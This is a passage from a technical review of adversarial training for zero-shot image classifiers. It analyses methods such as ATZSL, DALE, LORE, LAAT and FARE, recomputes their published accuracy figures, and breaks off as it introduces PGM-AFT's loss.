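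The version in *ATZSL* also requires the loss to be convex in $\theta$, which it isn't for a deep network. Cevher's version doesn't require convexity, but the other conditions fail too. Networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several numbers. Both create points where the gradient doesn't exist, so the assumptions don't hold exactly, as *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) points out. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem also doesn't strictly apply because PGD doesn't solve the inner problem exactly.

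Mądry and colleagues knew of both problems and argued that neither matters much. The points without a gradient are so rare that training should never encounter one. If PGD finds only a local maximum, that is still the worst perturbation in some smaller region, and an update should make progress against an attacker confined to that region.

There may also be several equally bad perturbations. Mądry and colleagues claimed that moving the parameters against the gradient at any one of them, unless it is zero, reduces the worst loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk et al., 2023) disproved this. Mądry and colleagues had shown that the worst loss rises when the parameters move along the gradient, and inferred that it falls when they move the other way, but some functions rise in both directions. In Cevher's example, the loss is $\theta\delta$ with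 $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so the worst loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$, every $\delta$ is equally bad. If the attack picks $\delta=1$, the gradient is 1, so the update makes $\theta$ negative and the worst loss rises.

Training an image model against one perturbation can make it more vulnerable to another. Suppose one perturbation makes the model classify a horse as a deer, and another makes it classify the horse as a cow, with the same loss. An update based only on the first may increase the loss on the second, and therefore the worst-case loss.

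Latorre and colleagues designed a method that combines several perturbations to find an update that reduces the worst loss. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with it gained robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still performed better for networks with ReLU and batch normalization, a very common combination, and they say current theory can't explain why. The case for the usual procedure therefore rests mainly on experimental results.

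### Attacks on the class descriptions

An attacker might change the description of an unseen class instead of the image, for example by recording that zebras have no stripes. For this case, *ATZSL* keeps the images clean and perturbs the prototypes. If $P$ is the set of seen-class prototypes $p_j$ and $P'$ the perturbed set, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\alpha\,L(\theta,x,y;P)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\lVert p_j'-p_j\rVert_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for all }j}L(\theta,x,y;P')\Big]$$

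The change to the attributes is bounded in $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The image budget limits the change to any one pixel value, but this bound limits the change to the whole description, because a separate bound on each attribute would let an attacker change all of them by the full amount.

Attribute scores run from 0 to 100, and the largest training budgets were 27 for AWA2 and 54 for CUB. On AWA2, an attacker could use the whole budget on one attribute, lowering the zebra's score for stripes from 90 to 63, or change all 85 attributes by 2.9 each. CUB's budget is larger, but spread evenly over 312 attributes it allows almost the same change, 3.1 each.

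The algorithm changes every attribute of a prototype by $\epsilon/\sqrt q$, where $q$ is the number of attributes, so a single step uses the entire budget. In the formula, the attacker perturbs all seen prototypes together, but the printed algorithm picks one class at random in each step and resets the other prototypes to their clean values. Taken literally, it trains against an attacker who alters only one prototype at a time, a much weaker attacker than the one in the formula.

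### A weight is not a limit

The ATZSL paper describes its method as a "constrained" optimization framework. The constraint applies to the attacker, who must stay within the perturbation budget. The framework sets no limit on the clean loss, which can rise during training whenever the adversarial loss falls enough to offset the increase.

Suppose training could produce either of two models. Model A has a clean loss of 0.4 and an adversarial loss of 2.0, and model B has losses of 0.7 and 1.1.

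| | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Total, $\alpha=0.5$ | Total, $\alpha=0.75$ | Total, $\alpha=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.80 | **0.56** |
| Model B | 0.7 | 1.1 | **0.90** | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The objective is lower for B when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and lower for A when it is 0.9, with the switch at 0.75. If the clean loss must be at most 0.5, only A qualifies, whatever the weights are. Someone with that requirement can't tell in advance that $\alpha$ must exceed 0.75, because the threshold depends on the losses of models that haven't been trained yet.

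Sometimes no weight leads to the same choice as the rule. For example, a third model C, with a clean loss of 0.5 and an adversarial loss of 1.8, meets the limit and is more robust than A, so the rule would choose it. But C never has the lowest weighted sum. It comes closest at $\alpha=0.75$, where its total is 0.825 against 0.80 for the other two.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain when this happens. If one plots the adversarial loss of the best models against their clean loss, minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses can reach only the models on the curve's convex envelope, which has the shape of a string pulled tight beneath the curve. Model C lies just above the straight line from A to B, so no weighting can reach it. The trade-off curves of deep networks needn't be convex, and one can't check whether a curve is convex without already knowing it.

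Even where a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a point of the target. The smaller weights left the average at 54% or less, and the larger ones pushed it to 75% or more. A finer search might have found a weight that worked, but trying each one means training the model again.

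Ramirez and colleagues object to fixed weights only when a requirement is firm. If clean accuracy is one desirable quality among several, they accept that a weighted sum may be the better choice. *ATZSL* states no minimum clean accuracy, so the criticism applies more to the word "constrained" than to the method. Fixed weights are still in use, for example in the 2026 method of Cui and colleagues, where increasing the weight raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy.

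### Limiting the average clean loss

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, turned the clean loss into a real constraint. Among all classifiers whose average clean loss is at most $c$, they look for the one with the lowest adversarial loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\le c$$

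Gradient descent can't handle such a condition directly. The standard solution is a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\nu\ge0$ that acts as the price of exceeding the limit:

$$\max_{\nu\ge0}\ \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+\nu\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]-c\Big)$$

In Robey and colleagues' algorithm, DALE, $\nu$ starts at zero. Training alternates between updating the parameters with $\nu$ fixed and updating $\nu$ with the parameters fixed:

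$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \nu+\eta\,(\bar L_{\text{clean}}-c)\big)$$

Here $\bar L_{\text{clean}}$ is the current average clean loss and $\eta$ is a step size. The value of $\nu$ rises while the clean loss is over the limit and falls while it is under. In one CIFAR-10 run, $\nu$ grew for several epochs until the model met the limit. It then shrank, which gave robustness more relative weight in training.

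For any given $\nu$, this objective ranks models the same way as ATZSL's with $\alpha=\nu/(1+\nu)$. A multiplier of 1 corresponds to $\alpha=0.5$, and a multiplier of 3 to $\alpha=0.75$. Ramirez and colleagues point out that using a fixed weight is the Lagrangian method with $\eta=0$. In their experiment with the 70% target, 15 of 20 values of $\eta$ met it.

This method can make training oscillate, as the earlier example shows. Suppose training can produce only A or B, and the limit is 0.5. While the model is B, the clean loss is 0.2 above the limit, so $\nu$ rises. When $\nu$ passes 3, training switches to A, whose clean loss is 0.1 below the limit, so $\nu$ falls at half the speed until training switches back to B. The model is A two thirds of the time and the clean loss averages exactly 0.5, but training may stop while the model is B, with the clean loss above the limit. Real networks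 can change more gradually, but such oscillations do occur, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend damping the multiplier updates.

Robey and colleagues tested DALE on MNIST and CIFAR-10. DALE also searches for perturbations differently, adding random noise to each gradient step. These are the CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with 20 steps of PGD as the attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
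|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, limit $c=0.5$ | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, limit $c=0.8$ | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, limit $c=1.0$ | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE with $\nu$ fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE with $\nu$ fixed at 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

Loosening the limit lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, as it should. With $c=0.8$, DALE was better than TRADES on both measures.

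The evidence that the multiplier itself helped is weaker. Robey and colleagues conclude from the fixed-weight runs that DALE's robustness depends on updating $\nu$, and none of those runs reached 50% robust accuracy. But the run with $\nu$ fixed at 0.1 beat DALE with $c=0.5$ in both clean and robust accuracy. It also beat TRADES by nearly six points in clean accuracy, with about the same robust accuracy, so most of the improvement over TRADES must come from other parts of the method. Oddly, raising the fixed weight on the clean loss from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced clean accuracy.

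Robey and colleagues also prove a guarantee that a fixed weight lacks. With high probability, at least one solution of the training problem has a clean loss on new images of at most $c$ plus a margin that shrinks as the data grow. The proof assumes that the model is sufficiently flexible, that some model can meet the limit with room to spare, and that there is enough data for training losses to be close to those on new images. The guarantee doesn't cover unseen classes, because the new images must come from the same distribution as the training images. The experiments don't cover them either, because every test class was a seen class.

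### Limiting the change to each embedding

Unseen classes have no labelled images on which to measure the clean loss. The pretrained model's original embeddings can serve as a substitute because they require no labels. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) limits how far fine-tuning may move the embeddings from these originals.

They built on FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues' label-free method of keeping the embeddings of attacked images close to the original ones, and added a condition for clean images. If $f_0$ is the original encoder and $f_\theta$ the fine-tuned one, the problem is

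$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\lVert f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\rVert^2\le\rho\,\lVert f_0(x)\rVert^2$$

The condition applies to almost every image separately. A single multiplier could enforce it only on average, which would still allow large changes in individual embeddings. With $\rho=0.1$ and embeddings of length 1, nine embeddings could stay fixed while a tenth moved by a squared distance of 1, ten times the limit.

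LORE therefore gives each image a multiplier $\lambda(x)$, which a small neural network computes from the original embedding, with a final step that keeps it positive. For each batch, training attacks the images and updates the encoder five times. The loss is the adversarial distance plus $\lambda(x)$ times the amount by which the clean image's distance exceeds its limit. Training then updates the small network once, which raises $\lambda(x)$ for images over the limit and lowers it for the others. Early in training, many clean embeddings moved too far, especially with larger perturbation budgets, but the distances later settled mostly below the limit.

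A limit of $\rho$ guarantees that the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most $2\sqrt\rho$. For the usual setting of $\rho=0.1$, this bound is 0.63, and a sharper calculation lowers it to 0.32. This guarantee is weak because much smaller changes in similarity can alter CLIP's answers. Still, for embeddings scaled to length 1, the limit allows a squared drift of only about 0.10 on clean images. Cui and colleagues measured an average more than four times as large for TeCoA, which has no such limit, on images outside its training data.

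Unlike DALE, LORE has been tested on unseen classes. Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and evaluated it on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, two of which contain only ImageNet classes in other styles. They measured robust accuracy against two of AutoAttack's four attacks, with a perturbation limit of 2/255.

| Training budget | Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, robust |
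|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original CLIP | 59.8% | 0.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | FARE | 56.6% | 8.0% | 60.0% | 17.0% |
| 1/255 | LORE | 57.4% | 13.1% | 60.5% | 20.8% |
| 2/255 | FARE | 52.9% | 19.3% | 54.1% | 26.7% |
| 2/255 | LORE | 55.7% | 24.0% | 57.0% | 29.6% |
| 4/255 | FARE | 42.6% | 24.1% | 44.7% | 30.1% |
| 4/255 | LORE | 50.1% | 32.6% | 50.2% | 35.0% |

LORE did better than FARE in every comparison, and its advantage in clean accuracy grew with the perturbation budget used in training. At a budget of 4/255, its clean accuracy on the other datasets was 5.5 points higher than FARE's, and its robust accuracy was 4.9 points higher.

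This doesn't show that a constraint works better than a fixed weight on unseen classes, because FARE has no separate term for clean images. Khodabandeh and colleagues did compare LORE with a version of FARE that added such a term with a fixed weight, and LORE was more robust at the same clean accuracy. But they trained those models on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes and did not include them in the test on other datasets. The number of updates may also matter, because both methods trained for the same number of epochs, but LORE updates the encoder five times per batch instead of the usual once.

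The constraint also applies only to the images used in fine-tuning. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, and here the new data can be very different. When trained with perturbations of up to 4/255, LORE lost 9.7 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet and 13.8 on the other datasets. On satellite images, its clean accuracy fell from 46.1% to 17.7%, only two points above FARE's. On medical images of tissue, it fell from 62.3% to 50.0%, which is chance level for two classes.

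## The relation network and the results of training it adversarially

The objective that weights clean loss against adversarial loss can train any differentiable classifier. ATZSL applied it to a relation network, which learns how to compare an image with a class description instead of using a fixed formula such as the dot product.

### Learning to compare

*Learning to Compare* (Sung, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced relation networks for few-shot learning, in which a classifier gets a few example images of each new class. One network turns the image to be classified and the examples into embeddings. A second network takes an image embedding and a class embedding, joined end to end, and outputs a relation score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for matching pairs and towards 0 for all others.

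For zero-shot learning, an attribute vector replaces the example images and has its own embedding network. The rest of the design stays the same.

The argument for learning the comparison is that a fixed one may be too simple. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance compare two vectors number by number, so the embedding networks have to arrange all images and classes to suit that rule. Sung and colleagues built an artificial matching problem that a relation network solved but a learned linear distance could not, even with two extra embedding layers before the distance.

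On clean images of unseen classes, the zero-shot version of the relation network was 64.2% accurate on AWA2 and 55.6% on CUB, close to ALE's 62.5% and 54.9%. It did much better than ALE in the generalized setting, with a harmonic mean of 45.3% on AWA2 against ALE's 23.9%. Even so, its accuracy there was only 30.0% on unseen classes, compared with 93.4% on seen ones.

### ATZSL's version

ATZSL's network has three parts:

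1. ResNet-34, a standard image network with earlier training on ImageNet, turns the image into 512 numbers.
2. A small attribute network turns the class prototype into another 512 numbers.
3. A relation module with one hidden layer of 400 units takes all 1,024 numbers and outputs a single relation score.

Sung and colleagues kept their image network frozen for zero-shot learning, but ATZSL trains all three parts. It also replaces their squared-error loss with softmax and cross-entropy over the seen classes. Suppose there are three seen classes, and an image of a horse scores 2.0 for "horse", 1.0 for "cow" and 0.1 for "fox". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 65.9%, 24.2% and 9.9%, so the loss is $-\log 0.659$, or 0.42.

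Scores limited to the range from 0 to 1 would work badly, because a softmax over 40 seen classes with a temperature of 1 could then give the right class a probability of at most $e/(e+39)$, or 6.5%. *ATZSL* doesn't mention limiting its scores to this range.

At test time, the prototypes of the unseen classes replace those of the seen ones. If the unseen classes are zebra and giraffe, the same network might score a new image 1.4 for "zebra" and 0.9 for "giraffe", and so predict "zebra" with a probability of 62%. In the generalized setting, the network scores the image against all the prototypes, seen and unseen.

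### Why a defence might carry over

An ordinary classifier has a separate set of output weights for each class, so a new class would need new weights that adversarial training had never adjusted. In a relation network, the class description is an input, and the same parameters produce every score. If tigers are a seen class and adversarial training makes ResNet-34 detect stripes reliably under attack, that should also help with zebras, because their description includes stripes too.

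This argument is limited because adversarial training makes a feature robust only if the feature helps separate seen classes, and telling a zebra from a giraffe may depend on a feature that doesn't. The relation module also learns from at most 40 prototypes on AWA2, in an 85-dimensional space, so it has to extrapolate to a new prototype. Other zero-shot models share parameters across classes too. ALE uses one matrix for all classes, and CLIP uses one image encoder.

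### Concatenation or product

Sung and colleagues concatenated the two embeddings but noted that other choices were possible. *ATZSL* justifies concatenation on the grounds that the more common dot product would amplify small perturbations.

The relation module's formula doesn't support this as a general rule. If $f$ is the image embedding and $g_j$ the attribute embedding of class $j$, the score is

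$$r_j=v^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Af+Bg_j+b)$$

apart from a constant, where $A$, $B$, $b$ and $v$ are learned. Without the ReLU, the image would add the same amount, $v^\top Af$, to every class's score, and the network would rank the classes in the same order for every image. The ReLU prevents this by setting negative numbers to zero, and which numbers are negative depends on the image and the class together. How far a perturbation of $f$ moves the scores then depends on the sizes of $A$ and $v$, which nothing in the design keeps small.

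An example with one image feature and two classes shows that either result is possible. The feature is 0.50, an attack lowers it to 0.49, and the classes have attribute embeddings of 1 and −1.

| Score | Lead of class 1 before | Lead after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, $fg$ | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Concatenation, $\mathrm{ReLU}(10f+g-5)$ | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Concatenation, $\mathrm{ReLU}(f+g-0.5)$ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

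The first concatenating scorer amplifies the perturbation five times as much as the product, and the second half as much.

*ATZSL* compares a version that uses the product with one that uses concatenation. The product version did worse on both the standard and the generalized test. But the researchers trained both versions with $\alpha=1$, that is, on clean images only, and say they did so for convenience. The result favours concatenation in an undefended model, but the experiment does not test whether that advantage survives adversarial training, which would itself push the weights towards values that amplify perturbations less. Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP works with cosine similarity, which is a kind of product, so using a product does not rule out robustness.

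### Results under attack

The main experiments compare ATZSL with four earlier zero-shot methods and with its own network trained only on clean images, none of which had any defence. For each attack, the tables give the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy on unseen classes. In the generalized setting, they give the harmonic mean of two values, one for clean images and one for attacked images, each of which is itself the harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy.

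These results are for the iterative attack, which resembles PGD and used nine steps. "Best rival" means whichever of the five rivals did best in that test.

| Setting | Budget | AWA2, ATZSL | AWA2, best rival | CUB, ATZSL | CUB, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 51.5 | 38.1 | 49.2 | 24.8 |
| Standard | 2/255 | 48.3 | 30.9 | 43.5 | 20.3 |
| Standard | 4/255 | 40.6 | 20.9 | 37.7 | 16.7 |
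| Generalized | 1/255 | 25.8 | 5.3 | 33.5 | 9.5 |
| Generalized | 2/255 | 19.7 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 4.4 |
| Generalized | 4/255 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 15.3 | 3.5 |

The fairest baseline is the same network trained on clean images, which scored 19.2 on AWA2 and 14.7 on CUB in the standard setting at 4/255. Adversarial training raised these scores to 40.6 and 37.7. Every test image in this setting belongs to an unseen class, so some of the robustness learned on seen classes transferred. The experiment can't show whether the transfer came from the relation module or the image network.

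The improvement was larger on CUB. At 1/255, this was because the undefended models did worse there, while ATZSL's scores on the two datasets were similar. *ATZSL* instead suggests that CUB's fine-grained images yield more reliable adversarial examples.

### From harmonic mean to robust accuracy

A harmonic mean hides the two accuracies that went into it, but one can recover the robust accuracy $b$ if the clean accuracy $a$ is known. Since $H=2ab/(a+b)$, multiplying out gives $Ha=b(2a-H)$, and therefore

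$$b=\frac{aH}{2a-H}$$

*ATZSL* shows its clean accuracies only in charts. For the standard setting, 60% is a reasonable assumption, since Sung and colleagues' network averaged that across the two datasets. For AWA2 at 4/255, this gives $b=60\times40.6/(120-40.6)$, or 30.7%. The same formula gives the other results.

| Dataset | Budget | Harmonic mean | Robust accuracy if $a=60\%$ | Clean-robust gap |
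|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2 | 1/255 | 51.5 | 45.1% | 14.9 points |
| AWA2 | 2/255 | 48.3 | 40.4% | 19.6 points |
| AWA2 | 4/255 | 40.6 | 30.7% | 29.3 points |
| CUB | 1/255 | 49.2 | 41.7% | 18.3 points |
| CUB | 2/255 | 43.5 | 34.1% | 25.9 points |
| CUB | 4/255 | 37.7 | 27.5% | 32.5 points |

The assumed clean accuracy affects the gap much more than the robust accuracy. For AWA2 at 4/255, a clean accuracy of 50% would mean a robust accuracy of 34.2% and a gap of 15.8 points. If the clean accuracy were 70%, the robust accuracy would be 28.6% and the gap 41.4 points.

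The tables set a lower limit on the gap between clean and robust accuracy. A harmonic mean can't exceed the larger of its two numbers, so ATZSL's clean accuracy on AWA2 must be at least 51.5%, its highest harmonic mean under any image attack. If it is exactly 51.5%, robust accuracy at 4/255 is 33.5% and the gap is 18 points. Any higher clean accuracy would make the gap wider. The same reasoning gives a gap of at least 21 points for CUB.

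In the generalized setting, Sung and colleagues' clean harmonic mean of 45.3% on AWA2 can be used as an estimate of $a$. ATZSL's score of 13.9 then implies that the harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy falls to about 8% at 4/255, and the best rival's score of 2.4 implies about 1%. ATZSL doesn't calibrate its scores, and a different balance between seen and unseen classes might raise these numbers. Peng and colleagues later found such an improvement for undefended models.

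### The strength of the attacks

The six attacks in these experiments were common choices in 2019, before AutoAttack. Several details suggest that they did not find the worst perturbations.

If the undefended relation network, trained only on clean images, was 60% accurate on clean AWA2 images, its score of 19.2 implies 11.4% accuracy under the iterative attack at 4/255. That is slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, whereas an attack designed to cause wrong answers should push accuracy well below 10%. For comparison, the original CLIP fell to 0.0% at only 2/255 in LORE's tests.

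At the smaller budgets, the nine-step iterative attack also did slightly less damage to ATZSL on AWA2 than the one-step FGSM attack. The harmonic mean was 51.5 under the iterative attack and 50.7 under FGSM at 1/255, and 48.3 and 47.2 at 2/255. Clean accuracy is the same in each pair, so robust accuracy was higher under the iterative attack. With a well-chosen step size, nine steps should find a perturbation at least as harmful as one step does.

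Three of the other attacks, DeepFool, CW and ZOO, search for the smallest change that causes an error, and the experiments set no limit on its size. An attacker with no limit could turn any picture into a picture of something else, so the remaining accuracy mostly reflects when the search stopped. DeepFool and CW ran for nine steps. ATZSL's scores of 40.2 to 51.2 under these three attacks are therefore hard to interpret as robustness to changes of any particular size.

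The robust accuracies in the table above are best read as upper limits. The comparison with undefended models is more reliable, because all the models were tested with the same attacks and ATZSL outperformed the others by a wide margin every time.

### Ablations, clean accuracy and cost

The network did worse than the full method under every attack when it was trained only on adversarial images ($\alpha=0$). Adversarial training was also applied to two of the rival methods, DEM, which maps class descriptions into the space of image features, and LDF, which learns extra features that no attribute describes. Both became much more robust than their original versions but remained behind ATZSL.

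This second test shows that much of ATZSL's lead in the main tables comes from adversarial training, which the rival methods did not receive there. The relation network might explain the rest, but *ATZSL* also notes that its network was already more accurate than the rivals on clean images. The researchers left out the two rivals that generate artificial features for unseen classes because they could not adapt those methods to image attacks.

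The abstract describes the loss of accuracy on clean images as negligible. This is plausible, because training gave clean images half the weight and used mostly small perturbations, but the printed tables can't confirm it. They are compatible with any clean accuracy on AWA2 from 51.5% upwards, which could mean no loss or a loss of several points. For unseen classes under attack, the conclusion reports a "large accuracy gap" between clean and adversarial images.

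Training time is better documented. One iteration on AWA2 took 378 seconds, including 226 to find the adversarial images and 22 to run them through the network. Without those two steps, it would have taken at most 130 seconds, so adversarial training made it nearly three times as long. *ATZSL* calls this overhead negligible in view of the improvement. That understates the increase, but the overhead is manageable, since the maximum of 300 iterations would take about 32 hours and classifying an image afterwards takes no longer than before.

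The researchers also trained and tested separate models against altered class descriptions. On CUB, under the iterative attack at the largest budget of 54, the best undefended model had a harmonic mean of 3.7, and ATZSL had 18.3. At 60% clean accuracy, these correspond to robust accuracies of 1.9% and 10.8%, while guessing among 50 birds would give 2%. On AWA2, at half the budget, the harmonic means were 20.2 and 31.8. Small, well-chosen errors in the descriptions can be as harmful as changes to the image.

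### Aligning clean and adversarial features

The ATZSL paper describes a plan to narrow the remaining gap with "multi-level distribution alignment", which would make the model's features for clean and adversarial images statistically similar. A month later, *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019), whose co-authors include ATZSL's first author, applied this idea to few-shot learning in a method called MDAT.

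The method works at two levels. It trains on many small tasks, each with five classes and five example images per class, so that training resembles the test on new classes. Within each task, it adds two penalties to the clean and adversarial losses. The first is the squared difference between the class predictions for a clean image and its perturbed copy. The second compares the features of many small regions in the two images, and its main term is

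$$(\mu-\mu')^\top\,\Sigma_S^{-1}\,(\mu-\mu')$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average features of the clean and the perturbed image, and $\Sigma_S$ describes how features vary among the example images of that task. A shift counts more in directions where the examples hardly vary. Another term compares how the features vary within each image.

The next table gives accuracy on new classes in miniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, under a PGD attack. Adversarial logit pairing is an earlier method that also penalizes differences between clean and adversarial predictions.

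| Training | Clean | 0.8/255 | 1.8/255 | 2.6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.9% | 19.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 66.7% | 54.0% | 38.0% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 66.3% | 56.0% | 41.7% | 32.2% |
| MDAT | 67.7% | 56.5% | 41.7% | 32.4% |

MDAT reduced the gap between clean and robust accuracy at the largest budget from 39 points to 35. Nearly all of that reduction came from matching the predictions. In a separate test with FGSM, adding only the prediction penalty to adversarial training raised robust accuracy at the largest budget from 32.9% to 37.0% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. Adding only the feature penalty, which aligns the feature distributions and is the part ATZSL had planned to borrow, left robust accuracy at 32.9% and raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

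The small training tasks had a larger effect on clean accuracy, raising it from 52.6% to 67.3% in an adversarially trained model. They also raised it by 17 points in an ordinary model, so the gain is mainly a benefit of few-shot training in general.

These results may not apply to zero-shot models, which have attribute vectors but nothing equivalent to the clean example images that come with few-shot classes. Li and colleagues assume the attacker can't alter those images, and the feature penalty uses them to set its scale.

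Defences for attribute-based models are still rare. In 2025, Peng and colleagues listed four earlier studies of adversarial robustness in zero-shot learning: ATZSL, two by Yucel and colleagues, and HAS, which trains on mild perturbations but was never tested under attack. Their own paper introduced new attacks but no defence. The three modern models they used are far more accurate on clean images than ATZSL's relation network, and it would be useful to know how these models perform after adversarial training.

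### Fixed texts as targets

Research on defences moved from attributes to text embeddings. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* calls ATZSL's gain over undefended models mild, which understates the published results, and objects that attributes are hard to obtain. Its method, LAAT, needs only class names. Like TeCoA, it uses CLIP's fixed text embeddings, here called anchors, as targets for attacked images. To handle an unseen class, one adds its anchor. If the network has learned about lions, it should map images of tigers close to the "tiger" anchor.

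LAAT therefore has no learned scorer. It compares image and class by cosine similarity, the kind of product that ATZSL avoided.

The difficulty is that CLIP's text embeddings lie close together. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the average cosine similarity between two anchors was 0.76 with the text encoder that LAAT uses. Anchors this close leave little room between classes, so a small shift in the image embedding can change the answer, and adversarial training barely progressed. LAAT spreads them out in four steps:

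1. Find the centre of all the training anchors.
2. Measure the angle between each anchor and the centre.
3. Multiply every angle by the same factor, chosen so that the largest becomes 90 degrees.
4. Move each anchor away from the centre to its new angle, without changing its direction from the centre.

For example, two anchors that are each 30 degrees from the centre, in directions at right angles to each other, have a cosine similarity of $\cos^2 30°$, or 0.75. If the farthest anchor is at 40 degrees, the factor is 2.25, the two anchors move out to 67.5 degrees, and their similarity drops to 0.15. On CIFAR-100, the average similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.20. Recognising new classes depends on neighbouring anchors staying neighbours, and they mostly do. The same factor applies to unseen classes.

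LAAT also changes the loss. Plain anchor training maximizes the similarity between an attacked image and its own anchor. Cross-entropy asks only that this similarity be higher than the similarity to the other anchors, which is easier to achieve. A last term, the smoothness loss, rewards similarity between the embeddings of the clean and the attacked image. It uses no labels. These are the effects on new classes from CIFAR-100, with five classes to choose from and a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255:

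| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Original anchors | 41.9% | 27.9% |
| With expanded anchors | 47.0% | 32.7% |
| With cross-entropy too | 54.0% | 37.7% |
| With smoothness loss too | 55.6% | 40.1% |

Each change improved both accuracies on these unseen classes, so raising one did not lower the other. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 36.5%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing. The full method also beat three few-shot methods that had one example image of each new class but no class names.

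The researchers then trained larger networks on ImageNet and tested them on ten other datasets, again with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With image networks of the same size, LAAT reached 23.3% robust accuracy on AWA2 and TeCoA 1.5%, though TeCoA was designed for a budget of 1/255. LAAT's result covers all 50 animals in AWA2, many of which are ImageNet classes. Only ten are certain to be unseen, because Xian and colleagues set them aside for that purpose, and LAAT's accuracy on those alone could be much lower. The comparison also leaves out clean accuracies, so it doesn't show how much the robust training lowered them.

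That drawback could be serious, because LAAT takes only the text encoder from CLIP. Its image network learns from ImageNet alone, without the captioned images that trained CLIP's image encoder. On pictures unlike those in ImageNet, even the more robust of LAAT's two networks reached robust accuracies of only 4.8% on textures and 5.2% on scenes.

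## Preserving image-text relationships during adversarial fine-tuning

Unlike LAAT's image network, CLIP's image encoder already matches images to a wide range of texts, and fine-tuning must preserve those matches while making the encoder robust. TeCoA's loss preserves only the matches that help the model pick the correct ImageNet class name. Most later methods therefore penalize differences between the fine-tuned model and the original CLIP.

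### Matching the embeddings

FARE, the label-free method from *Robust CLIP*, compares image embeddings. For each training image, an attack searches for the perturbed copy whose embedding lies farthest from the original model's embedding of the clean image. Training then pulls that embedding back:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\lVert f_\theta(x')-f_0(x)\rVert^2$$

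Here $f_0$ is the original image encoder and $f_\theta$ is the fine-tuned one. The loss has no other terms and uses no labels or texts, so any collection of images would work, although the researchers used ImageNet for a fair comparison with TeCoA. Because the attacker may leave an image unchanged, a small loss on an image also means that its clean embedding is close to the original.

Staying close to the original embedding limits the change in similarity to every possible text, including the texts of unseen classes. If $g(t)$ is the embedding of a text $t$, then

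$$\big|\cos(f_\theta(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\rVert}{\max(\lVert f_\theta(x)\rVert,\lVert f_0(x)\rVert)}$$

For example, if the two embeddings are 0.5 apart and the longer one has length 10, no cosine can change by more than 0.1. LORE's guarantee follows from this bound, which is weak for the same reason.

FARE compares the embeddings before CLIP scales them to length 1, so it also preserves their lengths. TeCoA's loss depends only on cosines, so fine-tuning could double the length of one embedding and halve another without changing the loss. These changes in length don't affect CLIP's own classification, but they can affect language models such as LLaVA, which use CLIP's image features without that scaling.

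The researchers put each fine-tuned encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. With encoders trained at 4/255, the average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks was 65.0 for FARE and 55.2 for TeCoA, compared with 76.2 for the original CLIP. Under attack at 4/255, FARE scored 26.3, TeCoA 24.0 and the original CLIP 1.0. FARE therefore preserved information that is useful for tasks well beyond classification.

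### Matching the predictions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, took a different approach, PMG-AFT, which compares class probabilities. It keeps TeCoA's loss and adds a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

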